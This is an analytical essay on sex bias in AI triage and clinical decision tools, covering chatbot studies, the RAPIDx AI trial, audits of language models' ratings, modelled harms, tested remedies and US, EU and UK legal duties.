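In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used a chatbot and others used their usual sources. When given the full cases directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, and they chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual sources.

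The experiment is relevant to same-case tests, although the team did not design it to study sex bias. Those tests give the model a complete case, but real users often leave details out. If a woman mentions tightness in her chest but not that it came on while she climbed stairs, the model has less information, and her stated sex may then have more influence on its answer.

Little is known about the AI triage tools that clinics already offer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies. The reviewers rated all three studies of diagnostic accuracy at high risk of bias, mainly because of how patients were selected.

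### Triage software in three emergency departments

The best-known claim that AI has made triage fairer comes from Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. They studied software that three emergency departments in Yale's health system adopted between 2021 and 2023. It recommends an urgency level to the nurse, who makes the decision. The program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, rather than an LLM, and its inputs include age and sex, according to the news report *What if AI ran ER triage?*

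*Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Triage* (Alasmari, Almowald and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of e-triage, an earlier tool from Levin's team, on 172,726 visits. Among patients whom nurses had rated 3, the tool identified more than 10% as needing faster care. Of those it identified, 6.2% needed critical care, compared with 1.7% of the others, and 45.4% were admitted to hospital, compared with 18.9%. Software like this predicts what happens to patients instead of copying nurses' ratings, but bias in doctors' admission decisions can still affect it.

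A webinar notice from Becker's Hospital Review, *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, credits the software with detecting severe illness more accurately, "especially for marginalized groups", and with cutting the time to first care by 33%. But reviewers cite Hinson's study for its results on racial and ethnic minorities and patients with limited English, not on women and men. These sources are therefore not good evidence that the software narrowed the gap between the sexes, since a tool can treat Black and white patients more equally and still rate women's cases as less urgent than they are.

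The researchers also have a stake in the software. Hinson, Levin and a third member of the team list an affiliation with its maker, Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, and ACEP Now discloses that Hinson, Levin and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to royalties from the kind of technology they evaluated. The study compared care before and after the change, during a pandemic that altered who came to hospital and how long they waited. The result may still be right, but a randomized trial by outsiders would be more convincing.

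The meta-analysis *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* used a model to project the effects of triage software in general. Per 10,000 emergency visits, it projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. These ranges depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

### RAPIDx AI and the 2026 analysis by sex

The largest relevant randomized trial is RAPIDx AI, run in 12 South Australian emergency departments in 2023. It enrolled 14,131 patients who had a troponin test, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2024). The researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals rather than individual patients (cluster randomization), with six using an AI tool and six continuing as usual. When a patient's troponin was high, the tool estimated the chance that the cause was a heart attack due to a clot rather than another illness, and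 suggested treatment.

The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem, 58% of them women:

| Result | AI hospitals | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned heart-related readmission within 6 months | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| Angiography in patients not classed as having a clot-type heart attack | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Statins in patients classed as having one | 81.8% | 68.0% |

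The tool changed what doctors did but not how patients fared over six months. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14). Among patients sent home from the emergency departments, 0.86% in the AI hospitals and 1.1% in the others died or had a heart attack within 30 days, so the drop in angiography did not appear to put them at risk.

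Neither organization's account compares women with men. On 29 August 2026, a speaker from the Victorian Heart Hospital in Australia presented *Artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support may reduce sex disparities in suspected ACS* (2026) at the European Society of Cardiology's congress. It is a sub-analysis of a cluster-randomized trial, almost certainly RAPIDx AI, whose leaders work at the same hospital.

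The "may" in that title is appropriate, because even a large trial is small for testing whether a tool helps women more than men. The main analysis included about 1,760 women, and the tool classed only 578 patients of either sex as having a clot-type heart attack. Showing a difference in benefit between women and men takes roughly four times as many patients as showing an overall benefit of the same size.

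If men had been getting most of the needless angiograms, the tool could have narrowed the gap by reducing men's tests, without any more women getting the angiograms they needed. That would still be an improvement, because angiography carries risks, but it would not help women whose heart attacks doctors miss.

The tool also cannot help a woman who never has a troponin test. And better information does not always lead to treatment. Cardiovascular Business reported that two Mayo Clinic doctors called the lack of a first-year benefit in Lee's troponin trial "not surprising" because doctors treated women less than men even after a clot-type heart attack.

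### Whether AI systems are more biased than clinicians

People who say that AI amplifies bias may mean that the gap between women and men is wider in AI advice than in clinicians' own decisions. They may also mean that a bias of the same size reaches more patients, or that biased advice enters the records that developers use to train later models. The evidence differs for each claim.

There is no good evidence that AI has a wider gender gap than clinicians for chest pain. Emergency workers in Coisy's study rated a man's case as an emergency 13 points more often than an otherwise identical woman's, while DeepSeek, the most skewed model in *EQUITRIAGE*, had a net gap of about 7 points. The cases and rating scales differed, so this does not show that DeepSeek is fairer than the workers. For headache, Claude's gap between 25-year-old men and women was wider than in almost any experiment on clinicians,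 but no clinicians judged the same message. The skewed cases that GPT models wrote for Krieger and colleagues do not settle the question either, because they were not advice.

Clinicians' own decisions do not always disadvantage women, either. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites research in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be undertriaged. An AI system that copied these triage decisions would disadvantage Black men, and an audit that compared patients only by sex could miss this.

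*Evaluating the potential impact of AI on urinary tract infection diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test because it compares AI and physicians on the same patients, using emergency department records. The model overdiagnosed and underdiagnosed less often than physicians in every demographic group. The study also measured unevenness across groups as the standard deviation of performance divided by its mean. The model was more even than physicians on accuracy (0.039 against 0.080) but less even on the diagnostic odds ratio (0.48 against 0.33), which measures how well a diagnosis separates ill patients from healthy ones. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so neither difference is reliable. Still, a model can outperform physicians in every group and be less even across groups. A hospital would then have to decide which matters more, though most patients would presumably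 prefer the better diagnosis.

### One bias applied to many patients

Copying a bias does not by itself increase the number of women harmed, but it can change which women are harmed. If software rates women as the average nurse does, about as many get a low rating as before. In Bordeaux, the gap was narrower when the nurse had more experience, so a woman who would have seen an experienced nurse could be worse off with this software, and one who would have seen a new nurse could be better off.

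The greater danger is that several people rely on the same advice. Suppose, in an invented example, that the nurse and the doctor each have a 10% chance of overlooking a woman's heart attack. If their errors are independent, both overlook it 1% of the time. In general, when each has the same chance p of an error and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both err with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

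If two clinicians each have a 10% chance of overlooking a female patient and their errors are independent, the chance that both overlook her is 1%. If they read the same AI rating and it raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, that chance rises to 5.5%. The second check becomes much less useful, even though neither clinician has become more biased.

Chatbots also advise people who are deciding whether to see a doctor, when previously nobody was giving them medical advice. A small bias in that advice could affect more women than a larger bias in one hospital, though some of those women would otherwise have relied on their own belief that heart attacks happen to men.

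### Advice that becomes training data

If nurses accept an AI's low ratings of women, those ratings enter the records, and a developer who trains the next version on them will teach it the same bias. Let g be the gap between women and men in this year's records, a the share of decisions that follow the AI, h the gap in the decisions that clinicians make on their own, and k the factor by which the model exaggerates the gap in its training data. If developers retrain the model every year, next year's gap is

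$$g_{\text{next}} = a\,k\,g + (1-a)\,h$$

When ak is below 1, the gap settles at

$$g^* = \frac{(1-a)\,h}{1-ak}$$

A model that copies its data exactly (k = 1) ends up with the same gap as the clinicians. If the model exaggerates the gap by 30% (k = 1.3) and clinicians follow it in 60% of cases (a = 0.6), the gap settles at 1.8 times the clinicians' own. If ak is above 1, the gap keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it.

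A model that copies the gender gap in past decisions without widening it still slows progress. Suppose training halves the gap in clinicians' own decisions, but 60% of decisions follow a model retrained each year on the previous year's records. The overall gap would still be 80% of its original size after one year and 61% after three.

The evidence for this loop is indirect. Clinicians in Adam's and Jabbour's experiments adopted a model's errors, and the effect may persist after the model is removed. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers who did a simplified diagnostic task with a biased AI kept making its characteristic error after the researchers removed the AI. If clinicians did the same, h would rise as well. The RAPIDx AI team has described its tool as a foundation for a health system that learns from its own data, and such a system would need to record which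 decisions the AI had influenced.

### From a biased rating to a missed heart attack

To see how much a biased triage rating might matter, imagine 1,000 women who come to emergency departments with chest pain. Nurses see AI ratings that put some of these women at a lower urgency level than men with identical cases. The number of additional heart attacks that doctors miss is

$$1{,}000 \times r \times g \times a \times m$$

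Here r is the share of the women who are having a heart attack, g the gap in the AI's ratings, a the share of those ratings that nurses accept, and m the added chance that doctors miss a heart attack because the woman's rating was too low. Every input below is an assumption, though studies give some guidance for most of them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women having a heart attack, r (assumed) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
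| Gap in AI ratings, g (assumed) | 1.1% | 7% | 13% |
| Biased ratings that nurses accept, a (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Added chance of a missed heart attack, m (assumed) | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Women rated less urgent because of their sex | 3 | 35 | 130 |
| Of these, women having a heart attack | 0.1 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Additional missed heart attacks | 0.002 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

The table's 4% is close to the share of women in Western Australia who had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days (4.4%), but in ReachMD only 2.4% of women in 25 US departments died or had a heart attack. Champetier and colleagues confirmed a heart attack in 18% to 19% of European patients whom doctors already suspected of having one, and in such a group every result in the table would be more than four times as high. The three gaps are for all complaints in Bordeaux, chest pain in DeepSeek's ratings, and Coisy's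 human raters. The table also assumes that the bias affects women with and without heart attacks equally.

The least certain input is m. A woman rated too low still usually gets an ECG and a troponin test, and in Western Australia only 2.9% of the women with one of these outcomes had gone home from the emergency department. Somewhat slower testing also seems to do little harm. Clinical Lab Products (2026) reported a trial of 67,624 visits at 20 hospitals in which 1.1% of patients died or had a new clot-type heart attack within 30 days when doctors repeated the troponin test after one hour, compared with 1.2% when they repeated it after three. So m is probably small where staff test everyone with chest pain, and much larger where a low rating means a woman is never tested.

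Delay is a more common harm than a missed diagnosis. In the middle column, 20 women with heart attacks wait longer for every one whose heart attack doctors miss. Alasmari and colleagues cite a study in which seriously ill patients whose urgency nurses underrated waited about 8 minutes longer than those rated correctly. That delay matters most when an artery is completely blocked, and least when the department does an ECG on arrival regardless of the rating.

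If all 6.5 million annual US emergency visits for chest pain involved such a system, and 57% were by women, as in the 25 US departments, the middle column would give about 260 additional missed heart attacks a year. The low column would give 8 and the high column about 3,800. That range is too wide to guide policy, but it shows that what staff do after the rating matters at least as much as the size of the AI's gap.

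These figures also compare the AI with perfectly equal treatment, not with how nurses treat patients today. If nurses working alone already have a 7-point gap, software with the same gap adds no missed heart attacks, and software with a smaller gap prevents some.

A woman at home has less protection. Suppose that 1,000 women ask a chatbot about chest pain and that 2% are having a heart attack (assumed). The chatbot has the same 7-point gap, and half of the women follow its advice (both assumed). If half of those who stay at home with a heart attack never get a diagnosis in time (assumed), the result is

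$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.07 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35$$

This is five times the middle estimate for the hospital, even though half as many of these women are having a heart attack.

### Needless tests for men and lost trust

The same gap could arise because the AI rates men as too urgent. In the middle column, that would happen to 35 men in every 1,000. If we assume a tenth of them had an angiogram they didn't need, that would be 3.5 procedures. A tenth is probably too high, since it was roughly the rate among patients with raised troponin in the usual-care hospitals of RAPIDx AI. If we also assume serious complications in 1% of procedures, about 0.035 men would be harmed, half the number of missed heart attacks in women. Needless urgency also hurts other patients, who wait longer when staff see someone else too early. Alasmari and colleagues cite a study of 5.3 million US visits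 in which nurses rated 28.9% of patients as too urgent and 3.3% as not urgent enough.

Lost trust is harder to measure. A woman who is told that her pain is anxiety, and later learns that it was her heart, has good reason to doubt the next reassurance, even a correct one. She may also decide not to seek care. Black patients' lower ratings of more biased providers suggest that patients may notice bias that a comparison of prescriptions would miss. Patients have less chance to notice bias in a chatbot, because each woman sees only her own answer. She may learn of it from a news report about other people's tests, as Babylon's users did, and then distrust the chatbot when it tells her to call an ambulance.

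## Tested remedies and legal duties

The most direct way to stop a patient's sex from affecting a model's ratings is to delete the patient's sex from the case. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews tested this and two changes to the instructions on all five models. No remedy helped every model, and each remedy made at least one model's ratings less stable.

### Deleting name, age and sex

Deleting the patient's name, age and sex cut Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1's directional ratio from 2.15 to 1.00.

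These results are less impressive than they look because the deletion made the two texts in each pair identical, so only noise could make their ratings differ. For the same reason, the rise in Nemotron's flip rate from 43.8% to 63.5% means the model became more erratic, not more biased.

A test like this cannot show whether the model now treats real women fairly. Suppose a woman takes a contraceptive pill, and the model infers her sex from her list of medicines and rates her as less urgent. Both copies of her case include the pill, so both get the same low rating, and the flip rate is zero. To find this bias, a tester would have to delete sex from the records of real women and men and compare the model's ratings with what later happened to the patients.

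The test does show what the deletion costs in agreement with the nurses. Young and Matthews measured this with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the share of cases that the nurse rated i and the model rated j, and E is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

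| Agreement with nurses | Original prompt | Name, age and sex deleted | Told to ignore demographics | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.446 | 0.510 | 0.359 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.431 | 0.366 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.268 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 0.208 | 0.372 | −0.017 |

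Young and Matthews considered a loss of up to 0.05 acceptable. With the deletion, Gemini, Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano stayed within that limit, while DeepSeek and Nemotron did not. Some of the loss may come from deleting age, which nurses have good reason to consider. The nurses' own ratings may also be biased, so a small drop in agreement with them isn't necessarily worse for patients.

In a further test, the team deleted the name and sex but kept the age. DeepSeek's directional ratio was then 1.25, and they concluded that age carries part of its bias against women. The ratio doesn't show this, because they seem to have compared each altered text with the original, which gave the same age and still stated the sex. If DeepSeek rates women too low because of the word "female", deleting the word will raise some of their ratings by a level, which the count will record as a flip against the woman.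 The 1.25 probably reflects bias in the original ratings, not bias that remained after the deletion. If so, a hospital could delete name and sex and still let the model see the patient's age.

### Clues that stay in the record

Young and Matthews cite *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* for the claim that deletion fails because other details reveal the deleted information. Ethan Zhang's study tested something slightly different. It took 220 emergency records from the Boston hospital and added one sentence at a time about the patient's circumstances, such as insurance, housing or means of transport. The sentences covered 32 topics, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. GPT-4o-mini then assigned an Emergency Severity Index level.

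For about three-quarters of the topics, the favourable and unfavourable versions led to significantly different ratings. For some topics, both versions moved the rating in the same direction, as if the model reacted to the topic and not to whether the sentence was favourable. Zhang also found that, among equally urgent cases at this hospital, white patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of severity would therefore favour white patients even without data on race.

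But all of Zhang's prompts still stated the patient's sex and race, so the experiment cannot show what happens when they are missing. Some of the sentences in the prompts were also medically relevant. A patient who left hospital within the past two weeks, or whose journey to the emergency department took over an hour, may well need more urgent care.

The same mechanism could work for sex. One of Zhang's sentences described a history of depression and anxiety, which women's records contain more often than men's. If a model assigns lower urgency to anyone with such a history, more women than men will wait longer, even if the patient's sex is deleted from the record. A developer would have to test whether the effect of the word "anxiety" on the model's output matches the patients' real risk.

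### Cases in which the model needs to know

Deleting patients' sex from a model's input can also harm them, because some tests and diagnoses depend on it. A troponin level of 20 nanograms per litre is above the Scottish trial's limit for women and below its limit for men. Zhang's instructions to GPT-4o-mini listed a possible ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding) among the reasons for a rating of 2. A model that doesn't know the sex of a 28-year-old with lower abdominal pain must either suspect ectopic pregnancy in men too or risk missing it in women.

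When a prompt leaves out the patient's sex, a model may also assume one. Wong described a 38-year-old with headache and blurred vision without giving the sex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash named idiopathic intracranial hypertension in 93% of its answers, nearly as often as for women of that age and far more often than for men.

One compromise would be to let sex raise the urgency but never lower it. The software would rate the case without knowing the patient's sex, then apply a short list of rules that need it, such as those for ectopic pregnancy and sex-specific troponin limits. It would not lower a woman's rating just because women have a lower average risk. This seems right for emergency triage, where the first tests are nearly harmless, but not for deciding whether to scan a patient with stable chest pain, where a lower risk can be a good reason not to test.

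Young and Matthews also propose rating every case twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and taking the most common answer. But when the two answers differ, neither is more common. Taking the more urgent one would solve this. Based on DeepSeek's flip rate and ratio, that rule would raise the rating of about 8.2% of women and 3.8% of men. Women and men with the same record would then get the same rating, apart from noise, but the rule would double the computing and make some ratings needlessly urgent.

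### Telling the model to be fair

The second remedy in *EQUITRIAGE* was an instruction in the prompt to judge only clinical severity, ignore age, gender, race and name, and treat identical cases identically. The third was an instruction to reason step by step, from the main complaint through the vital signs and expected tests to a rating.

The table gives the flip rates from the audit and the net gaps, calculated as before. A positive gap is a skew against women.

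| | Flip rate, original | Flip rate, told to be fair | Flip rate, step by step | Net gap, original | Net gap, told to be fair | Net gap, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 57.5% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 46.9% | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
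| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.9% | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

The instruction lowered Gemini's directional ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement. It did almost nothing for DeepSeek, which had the largest bias to begin with. It raised the flip rates of the other three models. One of them, GPT-4.1-Nano, had treated women and men about equally but now rated the man as less urgent far more often, creating a gap against men about as large as DeepSeek's gap against women.

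Young and Matthews suggest that telling a model to ignore demographics draws its attention to them. That explanation fits GPT-4.1-Nano's results, since noise alone would not produce a consistent gap against men. For Mistral, whose gap stayed near zero, the instruction may only have made the ratings less stable. Submitting the same case twice with the new instruction would test this.

Step-by-step reasoning did more harm. Agreement with the nurses fell in all five models, and Gemini's fell to chance because it rated 93% of the cases as 1, the most urgent level. DeepSeek's result shows why the directional ratio needs to be read with the flip rate. Its ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but it had nearly five times as many flips, so its net gap against women almost doubled.

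The audit's explanation is that a model asked to list risk factors treats each one as a reason for more urgency. At least for Gemini, the cause could instead be an error in extracting the ratings. The prompt asked for numbered steps, and if the extraction program sometimes picked up the "1" that began the first step, it would have recorded many ratings of 1. The limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer could have cut off some answers before the final rating, but the program failed to find a number in only five of 374,280 answers. Lee, Shang and colleagues had found that step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in two of three models that favoured women. The result in *EQUITRIAGE* is therefore a good reason to test a reasoning prompt before using it, but it is weak evidence that reasoning makes triage models worse.

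### Asking for urgency without a diagnosis

Wong argues that a model should judge urgency from the symptoms alone, separately from its list of likely causes, to prevent diagnostic substitution like that in the headache experiment. The paper does not test this. Wong also suggests that a longer conversation, in which the model can ask about weight and medicines, may reduce the bias, but says this needs testing too.

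Some evidence suggests that the first proposal may not help much. The original prompt in *EQUITRIAGE* asked for an urgency level and then a brief justification, but not a diagnosis, and DeepSeek still showed a strong skew against women with chest pain. A model may link sex to urgency directly, or it may in effect rely on a diagnosis that it does not write down. The complaints and models differed between the two studies, so Wong's proposal might still work for headache.

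The test would take few resources. A researcher could give each model the same messages in three formats (diagnosis first, urgency first, and urgency only) and compare the gaps between women and men. The test would need dozens of different complaints. Physicians would also need to rate each case, because a model that sends everyone to the emergency room would show no gap but would not be useful.

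### A compulsory checklist for clinicians

The best-known attempt to close a gap between women and men with software used a checklist rather than AI. Hospital patients are at risk of venous thromboembolism, in which a clot forms in a vein, often in the leg, and may travel to the lungs. Blood-thinning drugs reduce the risk but can cause bleeding. *Eliminating Health Care Disparities With Mandatory Clinical Decision Support* (Lau, Haider and colleagues, 2014) describes how Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore required its doctors to complete a computer checklist for each patient. The checklist covered risk factors for clots and reasons not to give the drugs, and the software then recommended a treatment.

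The team compared prescriptions before and after the change for 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 patients on general medical wards. The share of patients who got the recommended prevention ranged from 57% to 70% across racial groups before the change and from 85% to 92% afterwards. Among trauma patients, women had been less likely than men to get it. The journalist Jessica Nordell, writing in *The New York Times* in 2017, reported that 45% of women and 31% of men had missed out. That gap disappeared after the change. Lau and colleagues concluded that standardising care with information technology is an effective way to eliminate disparities.

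That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Any gap in treatment must also be small when almost everyone gets the right treatment. The study measured prescriptions rather than how many patients developed clots.

Still, the explanation is convincing. The checklist made doctors answer the same questions about every patient, and most of the answers were facts, such as recent surgery or cancer. Dutch telephone assistants, who also work through a fixed list, rated women and men with chest pain as about equally urgent. But chest pain is harder to reduce to a list, because even the HEART score depends partly on the doctor's impression of the patient's story.

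Evidence from ordinary clinics is weaker. Roberts, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools*, looked at how well 576 US primary care practices prevented heart disease, for example by controlling blood pressure. They found statistically significant gaps by race and sex overall, but only small, non-significant ones in practices that used decision support. Practices choose whether to use such tools, so those that do may be better run in other ways. The small gaps may also be real even though they were not significant.

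### What US hospitals must do

The main US rule on biased decision tools is section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule forbids these programmes to discriminate by sex, race, age and other traits through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

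Section 1557's definition of a patient care decision support tool covers more than AI. It includes paper triage flowcharts, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It excludes software for scheduling, billing codes and staffing, according to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, by the law firm McDermott.

The rule does not require hospitals to test a tool by sex. It sets no fairness measure or acceptable gap between the sexes, and McDermott notes that HHS has not specified how often hospitals must assess a tool. A hospital that asked its supplier for a fairness report might have made a reasonable effort, even if the report covered only calibration, a test that DeepSeek passed in *EQUITRIAGE*.

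The wording also gives hospitals an odd incentive to delete inputs that measure sex or another listed trait, because the duties to identify tools and reduce risk apply to tools with such inputs. A hospital that deletes them all may escape both duties, even if the software can infer a patient's sex from her medicines. The general ban would still apply, but nobody would have to look for violations. It is also unclear whether a triage note containing the word "she" counts as an input that measures sex.

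In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the rule in section 92.210 survived. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list it among the provisions struck down, and HHS confirmed that the others remain in force. The text was still in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, part of the online federal regulations, as of 15 July 2026. But HHS will no longer treat discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination under the regulation. This removes protection from transgender patients, one of the groups for which the evidence of skewed AI advice is strongest. Models in Omar's study recommended mental health assessments far more often for these patients.

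In July 2026, HHS also ended liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for "disparate impact", where a policy unintentionally harms one group more than another. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change affects only Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin but not sex. However, the government's stated policy since 2025 has been to eliminate such liability wherever it can.

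If that policy covered sex discrimination, the kind of evidence would matter a great deal. A same-case test shows that a tool gives a different answer because the record says "female", which looks like treating someone differently because of her sex. A tool that isn't given the patient's sex but disadvantages women through the medicines or wording in their records would have a disparate impact, which would be much harder to challenge.

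Enforcement of the rule is uncertain. Shortly before the 1 May 2025 deadline for hospitals to comply, the American College of Radiology warned that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear. The rule applies to hospitals, but it does not cover a company whose chatbot a woman consults at home unless that company itself receives federal health funding. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that medical device makers report performance by subgroups such as sex, but the draft is not binding.

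### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU puts more of the burden on the developer. Its AI Act of 2024 classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps against them. The data must also suit the people the system will be used on. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. Article 15 covers the feedback loop in which biased advice becomes training data, but only for systems that keep learning after they go on sale, so it may not cover a new version that a company trains on last year's hospital records.

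These articles do not require a same-case test or set a limit on the gap between women and men. A developer could comply by showing that its data contain enough women, even if the ratings in those data were biased.

The original timetable applied these duties to triage systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for medical devices. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices do not apply yet.

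Britain has no AI statute of this kind. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published principles for machine learning with its US and Canadian counterparts in 2021. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, data should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as sex, and test results should cover important subgroups. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

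The closest thing to a British duty to test by sex is in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies, including NHS hospitals, to consider how to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this requirement because it had never tried to establish whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An NHS hospital that bought triage software without checking for such bias would probably be in a similar position. The requirement does not apply to a private company that offers a chatbot directly to patients, but the Act still bans the company from discriminating as a service provider.

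### Reporting standards and the size of an adequate test

Researchers who publish a prediction model can follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist that covers how they addressed fairness and how the model performed in key subgroups. The 2016 SAGER guidelines recommend that authors in all fields report results separately by sex. Journals can require either, but neither includes a same-case test, and separate results for women and men can miss problems that such a test would find. Champetier's ECG model ranked patients about equally well in both sexes, yet more than half of the heart attacks it wrongly ruled out were in women.

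Hospitals could run a same-case test themselves. If q is the share of flips that go against the woman and F is the flip rate, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a skew is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1}{F}\left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Detecting a skew like DeepSeek's (F = 12%, q = 0.68) would take about 470 pairs, and one like Gemini's (F = 11.7%, q = 0.57) about 3,200. A hospital that already stores its triage notes could assemble either sample. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model, and run it separately for chest pain, where the gap can be much larger than the overall figure.

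Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every rating of 1 or 2 that a model gives. That would catch cases where the model overrates the urgency, but not a woman whom it wrongly rates 3 instead of 2. To protect such women, a hospital should also review a sample of the 3s, starting with patients who have chest pain.
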